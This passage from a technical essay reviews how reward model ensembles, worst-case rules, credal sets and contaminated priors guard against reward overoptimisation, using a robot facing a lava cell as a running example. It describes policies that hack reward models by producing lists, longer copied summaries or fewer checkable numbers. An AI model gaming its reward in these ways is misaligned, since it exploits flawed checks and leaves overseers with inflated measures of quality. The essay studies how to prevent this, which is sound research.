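When $\beta$ is very high, the formula gives the mean score, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, it gives the minimum. The variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ matches the formula exactly if the scores follow a normal distribution, but otherwise it can be too harsh. For the first row of the table with $\beta = 5$, the formula gives about -92, while the variance penalty gives -180, which is lower than any of the five scores.

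Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ equal to the weight on the KL penalty, so the developer doesn't have to choose another number. They acknowledge that the two weights serve different purposes and needn't be equal. Their work is theoretical, so it doesn't show which value works best.

### Two experiments from 2023

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They trained ensembles of five reward models on these labels. The reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each, and the policy had 1.4 billion. The models in an ensemble differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels, because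 human annotators disagree at least that often.

With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of the 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30%, or up to about 75% with flipped labels. With flipped labels, optimising the ensemble's mean reward still led to overoptimisation, but optimising the minimum or penalising variance did not.

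In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty both reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also took a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. Preventing it with a single reward model took a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

These results favor worst-case planning, but the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the responses, so the experiment couldn't show whether the labels misrepresented what people want.

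Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant, but not for a third, writing summaries that agree with their source. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so taking the minimum across reward models has the same zero-point problem as maxmin planning. They fixed the zero point by training each reward model so that the two scores in a comparison add up to roughly zero.

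On data like their training data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. An ensemble of models from different pretraining runs was therefore more diverse than one whose members shared a run.

This diversity improved the results. In one test, the largest reward models were used to select Reddit summaries by best-of-n sampling, and an even larger reward model compared the selected summaries with the policy's ordinary ones. Summaries chosen by the mean of a diverse ensemble won 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. The mean was usually among the best rules for combining scores, and the minimum was worse overall, though cautious rules did slightly better with smaller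 models on the Reddit task. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from using different reward models, and little from planning for the worst of them.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five ways policies exploited the whole ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

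All the ensemble's members rewarded these changes, so the ensemble didn't prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to disagree about examples near the boundary between good and bad responses, but can be overconfident about examples far from the training data. Optimisation can push a policy into regions where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way. The set then doesn't contain the right reward function, so maxmin's guarantee no longer applies.

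The lists are especially relevant to the choice of prior, because people's choices in the data hardly favoured them. The reward models must have scored lists highly partly because of something else they had in common, such as their architecture, their pretraining text or a link between lists and some other feature. These shared influences act as an implicit reward prior.

The formula from Hahami and colleagues has the same limitation. In the second row of the table, all five reward models score crossing at 0, so $P$ assigns zero probability to a score of -100. Any $Q$ that includes -100 then has infinite KL divergence, and the adversary can't choose it if the penalty on divergence has any weight above zero. Crossing therefore still scores 0, however cautious the developer makes the formula.

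The developer also can't detect such an error from the scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this by adding an amount to each response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error, which changes neither the scores nor the disagreement between judges. Five scores of 0 for crossing lava fit equally well whether the designer doesn't mind lava and all five models are correct, or the designer does mind and all five are wrong by 100. To tell which is true, the developer needs outside evidence, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem or the designer's answer to a question.

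Adding more reward models helps only if their errors differ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how quickly averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking as the number of models grows. But averaging doesn't remove an error that every model shares. Suppose each training run has a 10% chance of producing a reward model that scores lava at -100. If five runs are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the models does so, and an agent that plans with the minimum score then takes a detour. If the five models always agree, the chance stays at 10%. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges reduced the variance of the error only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would have.

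Afrin and Shihab also compared rules for combining five judges' scores on 120 school mathematics problems, each with 32 candidate answers. Selecting by the minimum score gave a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems and selecting by the mean gave one for 10.0%, a difference of one problem. The model that wrote the answers was small and only 3% of its attempts were correct, so this is weak evidence about any rule, but it doesn't suggest that the minimum has a large advantage.

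### Searching a larger set of rewards

More recent methods search a larger set for the worst reward function. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, consider every reward model that a network can represent and that still predicts people's comparisons well. They fine-tune an ordinary reward model to minimise

$$V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + c\,L(r)$$

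where $V_r$ is a policy's average score under reward model $r$, $\pi_r$ is best-of-n sampling with $r$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy. $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the comparisons. The first two terms lower the scores of the responses the search would pick, and the last stops the model from contradicting the data. Subtracting the reference policy's score cancels any constant added to $r$. The weight $c$ determines how large the set is in practice. Xu and colleagues used a weight of 10, based on a setting from earlier work.

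The experiments tested the method on summarizing Reddit posts, using a policy and a reward model with 1 billion parameters each. The policy's score was how often another language model rated its summary better than a human's.

| Reward model | Win rate without a KL penalty | Win rate with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.2% | 40.2% |
| Pessimistic | 40.8% | 36.0% |

The pessimistic reward model made the KL penalty unnecessary, but its best result was hardly better than that of ordinary training with the penalty. The method had a clearer advantage on film reviews, where the aim was to write positive text. It scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for the best alternative.

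Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a written or learned proxy reward and a reference policy. Their set contains every reward function that has a given correlation, $\rho$, with the proxy on the situations the reference policy visits. All the reward functions must have the same mean and standard deviation there, which fixes their zero points and scales by convention. The policy then maximises

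$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2}$$

where $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is the rescaled proxy and $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. The lower the correlation, the more a departure costs. At $\rho = 0.9$ the penalty has about half the weight of the proxy reward, and at $\rho = 0.4$ it has about 2.3 times the weight.

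Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose $\rho$. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. That value was 0.4 for RLHF and ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 in four simulated tasks, including traffic control and pandemic management. In the RLHF test, the proxy reward came from a model with 70 million parameters and the true reward from one with 8 billion. Their method had a better worst-case return than the alternatives and a competitive true reward, while an ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's true reward. But the worst-case comparison favours their method because it uses the same set of rewards that the method trains against.

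Another approach takes the worst case over the data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses the worst case among all data distributions within a chosen distance of the training distribution, both when fitting the reward model and when training the policy. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does the same for a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) divides each response into short spans and gives more weight to those with the highest training loss. The second and third papers report better results when the test data differ from the training data, but the second leaves reward hacking to future research.

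### Inputs unlike the training data

Robustness to changes in the data doesn't necessarily help with lava. If KL divergence defines the set, the adversary can only reweight existing examples, so it can't add a comparison involving lava if the data has none. Some distances also let the adversary alter examples, but an altered example keeps the label someone gave the original.

The guarantees for the larger sets have the same limit. Xu and colleagues assume that their network can represent the true reward, and they compare their policy only with policies that the data cover. In training, their method lowers the scores of responses that the search finds. If none of the sampled responses involves lava, the score for lava changes only through the network's generalisation from other cases.

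Liu and colleagues' set puts no limit on the reward of a situation that the reference policy never visits. If that policy never crossed lava, the worst-case reward for crossing is minus infinity, and a robot that followed the rule exactly would take the detour even if it lost a million units of reward by doing so. Their theorem excludes policies that enter such situations. In their evaluation, they removed the runs in which a policy entered one and reported separately how often that happened.

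Two methods try to measure when a reward model is unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) bases its uncertainty estimates on conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out examples. It reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets, but the usual conformal guarantee requires new cases to resemble the held-out ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes unfamiliar responses more directly, subtracting $\lambda$ times an estimate of a response's unfamiliarity from the reward. If five reward models score crossing at 0, a penalty above 4 would still make the robot take the detour. The same penalty could keep it away from the golden cell, and the developer has to choose $\lambda$ without evidence about either.

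The closest test to the lava problem is Liu and colleagues' pandemic simulation, where the proxy omits the political cost of restrictions, which the true reward includes. When they evaluated policies against worst-case rewards that included this omitted feature, the policy trained against the full set of rewards did almost as well as before. A second version, trained only against rewards built from the proxy's features, lost much of its advantage. This is good evidence for including rewards that depend on features nobody listed. But the researchers detected no situations in this simulation that the reference policy hadn't visited, so even the omitted feature arose in familiar situations, where the proxy's correlation with the true reward still limited the worst case.

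## Does a worst-case rule amount to choosing another prior?

A maxmin robot that keeps every $p$ from 0.01 to 0.10 takes the same route at the lava as a robot with a single prior of 0.10. More generally, under fairly mild conditions, an agent that plans for the worst prior in a set behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent with one prior from that set. Worst-case planning may therefore be only an indirect way of choosing a prior.

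### The minimax theorem

Let $C$ be a set of priors, and let $U(\pi,P)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under prior $P$. Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives conditions under which

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in C} U(\pi,P) \;=\; \min_{P\in C}\max_{\pi} U(\pi,P).$$

On the left, the agent commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the worst prior for it. On the right, the adversary picks a prior first, and the agent replies with the best policy for that prior. Moving second makes no difference here, although it is usually an advantage. The prior that gives the minimum on the right is the least favourable prior, $P^*$.

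It follows that the maxmin policy is a best response to $P^*$. Call the common value $v$. The maxmin policy earns at least $v$ under every prior in the set, including $P^*$. No policy can earn more than $v$ under $P^*$, so the maxmin policy earns exactly $v$ there.

The theorem assumes that the agent can randomise. Suppose a robot can go left, for a reward of 100 if its designer minds lava and 0 if not; right, for 0 if she minds and 100 if not; or straight on, for 40 either way. If the robot has no idea whether she minds and must commit to one route, maxmin selects straight on. No prior makes that choice optimal, because for any probability $p$ that she minds, left or right has an expected reward of at least 50. If the robot can toss a fair coin to choose between left and right, its expected reward is 50 whether or not she minds. Maxmin then selects the coin toss, which is also optimal under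 the prior $p = 0.5$.

The set of priors must also be convex and compact, which for a range of $p$ means that it has no gaps and includes its end points. A set containing only $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ would lack the least favourable prior, 0.5. The robot could earn 100 if it knew which of the two priors was right, but could guarantee no more than 50 if it didn't. A set containing every $p$ below 0.10 but not 0.10 itself has no worst member for crossing the lava. Credal sets are closed and convex by definition, so they meet these conditions whenever the list of candidate reward functions is finite.

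The same theorem holds for expected regret, with the roles of maximum and minimum reversed. Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, extend it to continuous states and actions. They require that regret is bounded and changes continuously with whatever the agent doesn't know, and that these unknowns range over a compact set. The possible values of an unknown lava reward would therefore need a lower limit, as in a range from -100 to 0.

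### The prior that each rule implies at the lava

For a maxmin robot with $p$ from 0.01 to 0.10, the top edge of the set is a least favourable prior, because crossing gets worse as $p$ rises and the detour stays the same. (It shares this status with every $p$ from 0.04 upwards, since the robot can always fall back on the detour.)

Minimax regret gives a less obvious answer. Suppose the robot allows every $p$ from 0 to 1. The expected regret is $96p$ for crossing and $4(1-p)$ for the detour. An adversary trying to maximize the robot's regret picks the prior that makes the two equal, $p = 0.04$. This is also the threshold at which an ordinary Bayesian robot is indifferent between the routes.

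If the detour loses 10 instead of 4, the two regrets are $90p$ and $10(1-p)$, and the least favourable prior moves to $p = 0.10$. The robot now acts as if its designer were two and a half times as likely to mind lava, although it has learned nothing about her and only the length of the detour has changed.

Suppose it meets two lava cells in one day, with detours that lose 4 and 10. If it treats them as separate problems, it acts as if the same designer minded lava with probability 0.04 at the first cell and 0.10 at the second. If it plans for both together, the least favourable prior puts that probability at 0.10 for both cells. It then always takes the detour at the first cell and crosses the second with probability 0.14.

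Maxmin is open to a similar complaint. Adding 100 to the reward of every outcome for a designer who minds lava made the maxmin robot switch routes. The same change also moves the robot's implied prior from the top edge of its set to the bottom.

The implied prior is therefore closer to a summary of the payoffs. It isn't a belief in the usual sense, since a belief about the designer shouldn't depend on how long the detour is. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, lists not having to specify a prior over models as an advantage of minimising regret. The programmer doesn't have to enter one, but when the theorem applies, the agent still acts as if it had a prior, which the payoffs and the limits of the set determine.

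### Why the least favourable prior isn't enough

Giving an ordinary Bayesian robot the least favourable prior does not guarantee that it will make the minimax-regret choice. Under that prior, $p = 0.04$, both routes have the same expected reward, so the robot might choose either of them or any mixture. Only one mixture, crossing with probability 0.04, minimises the largest expected regret.

| True $p$ | Expected regret of crossing | Expected regret of detour | Expected regret of the mixture |
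|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.84 |
| 0.04 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| 0.50 | 48 | 2 | 3.84 |
| 1 | 96 | 0 | 3.84 |

A Bayesian robot could use the least favourable prior, break the tie in favour of crossing, and still have a regret of 96. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) stress the same point in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*. When an agent has finitely many policies, at least two of them tie under the least favourable prior, and the minimax policy has to mix them.

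The theorem covers agents that know their reward function but are uncertain how their environment behaves. These agents minimise regret instead of maximising the worst-case reward, because an unrestricted adversary could choose a prior under which every reward is zero, which would make all policies equally bad.

The first experiment used a bandit whose arms give a reward of 1 or 0. With two arms and a discount factor of 0.9, the least favourable prior was roughly a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.8, the same for each arm. This is close to uniform, with slightly more weight near 0 and 1. With more arms, or a discount factor closer to 1, the prior had less weight near 0 and 1. The discount factor carries no information about the arms, so this prior too depends on what the agent values.

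In the second experiment, the agent had five steps to act in one of several small environments with random dynamics. For each of five generated sets of 16 environments, the experiment compared the minimax policy with the best policy for a uniform prior. The minimax policy had significantly lower worst-case regret, as expected, since it minimises that quantity.

The third experiment is the most informative about the shortcut. The environments had five states and two actions, their dynamics could take infinitely many forms, and each run lasted 1,000 steps. An approximate search produced both a minimax policy and a least favourable prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared this policy with the best responses they found to the least favourable prior and to a uniform one. They tested all three policies on six priors, including two between the uniform and the least favourable, and one that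 put all its weight on a standard test problem. Across all six, the minimax policy was the most robust overall. The search has no guarantee in this setting, and six priors are a small sample, but the result suggests that hedging makes a minimax policy more robust than a best response to the least favourable prior.

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, apply the idea to an agent that must cooperate with partners it has never met. They trained a population of partners who differed in how much they cared about others' rewards and how much they disliked losses, then trained the agent while an adversary adjusted the mixture of partners. A policy that maximizes worst-case reward over these mixtures is guaranteed to do at least as well on any other mixture as on the worst one. On tasks that included cooperative cooking, Villin and colleagues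 report more robust results than from training an agent against copies of itself or against a uniform mixture of partners. However, the guarantee covers only mixtures of partners in the training population, so if all of them were indifferent to lava, it would not apply to a partner who minds it.

### Soares's case against maxmin

If a worst-case rule implies a prior anyway, an agent might do better to choose its prior openly. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in 2014. He granted that people are often unsure what their probabilities should be, but denied that this calls for a different decision rule.

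His first complaint is that maxmin doesn't make an agent cautious. The agent assumes the worst about probabilities it doesn't know, but it will still take big risks when the probabilities are known. Suppose one option is worth 2 if the designer minds lava and 10 if she doesn't. The other is a gamble with a known 99% chance of losing 1,000 and a 1% chance of winning 99,400, so its expected reward is 4. A maxmin robot with no idea whether she minds lava compares 4 with 2 and takes the gamble, although it will almost certainly lose 1,000. A robot that put $p$ at 0.5 would value the first option at 6 and choose it.

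This complaint seems right. Someone who wants a robot to avoid likely disasters has to penalize them in the reward function or use a risk measure such as CVaR, because a credal set affects only uncertainty that somebody has chosen to treat as Knightian. Soares would put the caution into the utilities.

Soares also objects that a maxmin agent treats its own ignorance as a hostile force. He describes two Bayesian agents whose choices match the maxmin rule. One is certain that nature will settle every ambiguity against it, even about past events. The other cares only about what happens in the least convenient of the worlds it considers possible. He finds both unreasonable and concludes that the rule is too. In his example, one of two tennis players beats the other 99 times out of 100, but the agent doesn't know which is better. A bookmaker lets the agent stake 1 to win 2 on whichever player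 it chooses. A bet on either player has a lower expectation of -0.97, so the agent turns down an offer that looks clearly favorable.

The minimax theorem suggests an answer to this example, which is for the agent to toss a coin to decide which player to back. It then has a 50% chance of winning whichever player is better, and an expected gain of 0.5. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow the agent to value this mixture more highly than either bet, so a maxmin agent with a coin will bet. The rule also doesn't require a belief that nature is hostile. The adversary is a way of calculating which policy has the best guarantee, and a programmer may want that guarantee while thinking nature is indifferent.

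Soares makes a stronger objection when he argues that any line between ordinary and Knightian uncertainty is arbitrary. Users of infra-Bayesianism also have to decide where to draw that line.

### Putting probabilities on the priors

The orthodox alternative is a hierarchical prior. An agent that can't decide between several values of $p$ gives each one a probability and averages. If $\mu(p)$ is the probability of each value, the agent acts on

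$$p^* = \sum_p \mu(p)\,p.$$

Suppose the robot has two candidate values for $p$, 0.01 and 0.10. If it gives 0.10 a weight of 30%, then $p^* = 0.037$ and it crosses. If it gives 0.10 a weight of 40%, then $p^* = 0.046$ and it takes the detour. Two programmers who couldn't agree on $p$ now have to agree on whether the weight is above or below one third, and training without lava gives them no evidence about that either. Putting a further prior on the weights wouldn't avoid the choice, because averaging over it would again produce a single number that somebody had to choose.

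The extra level makes no difference to what a robot does before evidence arrives, but it does affect how the robot's probabilities change afterwards. Compare a robot whose 0.03 comes from a survey of 5,000 designers with one whose 0.03 is a programmer's default, given about as much weight as one designer's answer. Both cross the lava today. If each then meets another designer who minds, the first robot's probability for the next designer barely moves, while the second's jumps to about 0.52. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that defenders of single priors use this difference in stability to represent how much evidence lies behind a probability.

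Credal sets face a regress, because someone who objects that 0.05 is falsely precise could say the same of a set that runs from exactly 0.01 to exactly 0.10, and might ask for a set of sets. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that we should leave this "uncertainty escalator" at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the pragmatic reply that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires, and that sets can represent suspended judgement where single probabilities can't. That is a fair defence of using sets, but the programmer still has to decide how large a set to use.

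### Contaminating a prior

Robust Bayesian analysis starts from a prior that somebody is willing to defend and asks how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. One standard method mixes the base prior $P_0$ with an arbitrary prior $Q$ of weight $\varepsilon$:

$$C_\varepsilon = \{(1-\varepsilon)P_0 + \varepsilon Q \;:\; Q \text{ is any prior}\}.$$

Statisticians call this an $\varepsilon$-contamination set. One can think of $\varepsilon$ as the chance that the reasoning behind the base prior is worthless, in which case anything might be true. The set contains only the base prior at $\varepsilon = 0$ and every prior at $\varepsilon = 1$.

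With a base prior of $p = 0.01$, the highest $p$ in the set is $0.01 + 0.99\varepsilon$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Range of $p$ | Lower expectation of crossing | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | -1 | cross |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 to 0.0199 | -1.99 | cross |
| 0.03 | 0.0097 to 0.0397 | -3.97 | cross |
| 0.05 | 0.0095 to 0.0595 | -5.95 | detour |
| 0.10 | 0.0090 to 0.1090 | -10.9 | detour |

The robot switches from crossing to taking the detour at $\varepsilon = 3/99$, or about 0.03. It crosses if the programmer is 99% confident in his base prior and takes the detour if he is 95% confident.

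The lower expectation here equals $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the expected reward under the base prior plus $\varepsilon$ times the worst possible reward. Maxmin with a contaminated prior is therefore a compromise between averaging and planning for the worst outcome. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information* (2023) explains that one might want a compromise because a pure worst-case criterion ignores everything the learner knows beyond the list of possibilities, while a Bayesian one assumes that nature draws the truth from the learner's prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues trace a similar idea to Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, who in 1952 combined average and worst-case losses and also considered capping the worst-case loss. In the lava example, a cap of 50 on the possible loss would forbid crossing for any positive $p$.

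The two programmers' choices also differ in how much contamination they survive. The first programmer, who starts with $p = 0.01$, chooses to cross, and that choice survives only about 3% contamination. The second, who starts with $p = 0.10$, chooses the detour, which is best under every prior in his set until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.60, because contamination can lower $p$ only to $0.10(1-\varepsilon)$. A little contamination can multiply a small probability many times but can't reduce a larger one by much, so it overturns decisions to accept a small risk of disaster much more easily than decisions to avoid it.

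The two robots also differ in how much they can lose by choosing wrongly. At $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the first programmer's robot could lose 6.9 more by crossing than by taking the detour, whereas the second programmer's robot can never lose more than 4 by taking the detour.

A sensitivity analysis also shows when the choice of prior no longer matters. If the first robot has $\varepsilon = 0.10$ and sees one sign that is three times as probable if its designer doesn't mind lava as if the designer does, its highest $p$ falls from 0.109 to 0.039, and every prior in the set then favours crossing. If the evidence has no bearing on lava, the range stays as wide as before, and the programmer can see that his data haven't settled the question. A single prior of 0.01 gives a single posterior in both cases, which doesn't show whether the choice of prior still matters.

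### Justifying the size of the set

A programmer who has relevant statistics can use them to set the limits. Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, describes Henry Kyburg's version of this, in which the agent's probabilities form something like a confidence interval around the frequency observed in similar cases. Suppose a survey of 100 designers finds none who minds lava. At the 95% level, the highest share of designers who mind lava consistent with this result is 0.030, so a maxmin robot crosses. At the 99% level it is 0.045, so the robot takes the detour. Both levels are conventional, and the survey gives no reason to prefer either. If the survey had covered 1,000 designers and still found none who minded, the limits would be about 0.003 and 0.005, and the robot would cross at either level.

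Without direct statistics, a programmer could use Gärdenfors and Sahlin's reliability threshold. Bradley suggests judging reliability by how well each prior predicted earlier evidence. But he calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary and doesn't think rationality alone can determine it. For a first encounter with lava, the earlier evidence would have to come from other questions about what designers want, and somebody would have to judge whether those questions were similar enough.

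The contaminating priors also need a justification. The figure of 0.03 depends on allowing $Q$ to assign probability 1 to the designer minding. If the programmer thinks no sensible prior would assign this a probability above 0.5, the switch happens at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.06 instead.

A programmer doesn't have to defend a particular $\varepsilon$ if he can say which side of the switching point it lies on. The second programmer can do this easily, because he need only believe that his prior of 0.10 has at most an even chance of being worthless. The first has to decide whether he trusts a guess about lava more than 97%. If his guesses about designers have turned out badly one time in twenty, he has a reason to choose the detour. If he has no such record, he could ask the designer before the robot crosses.
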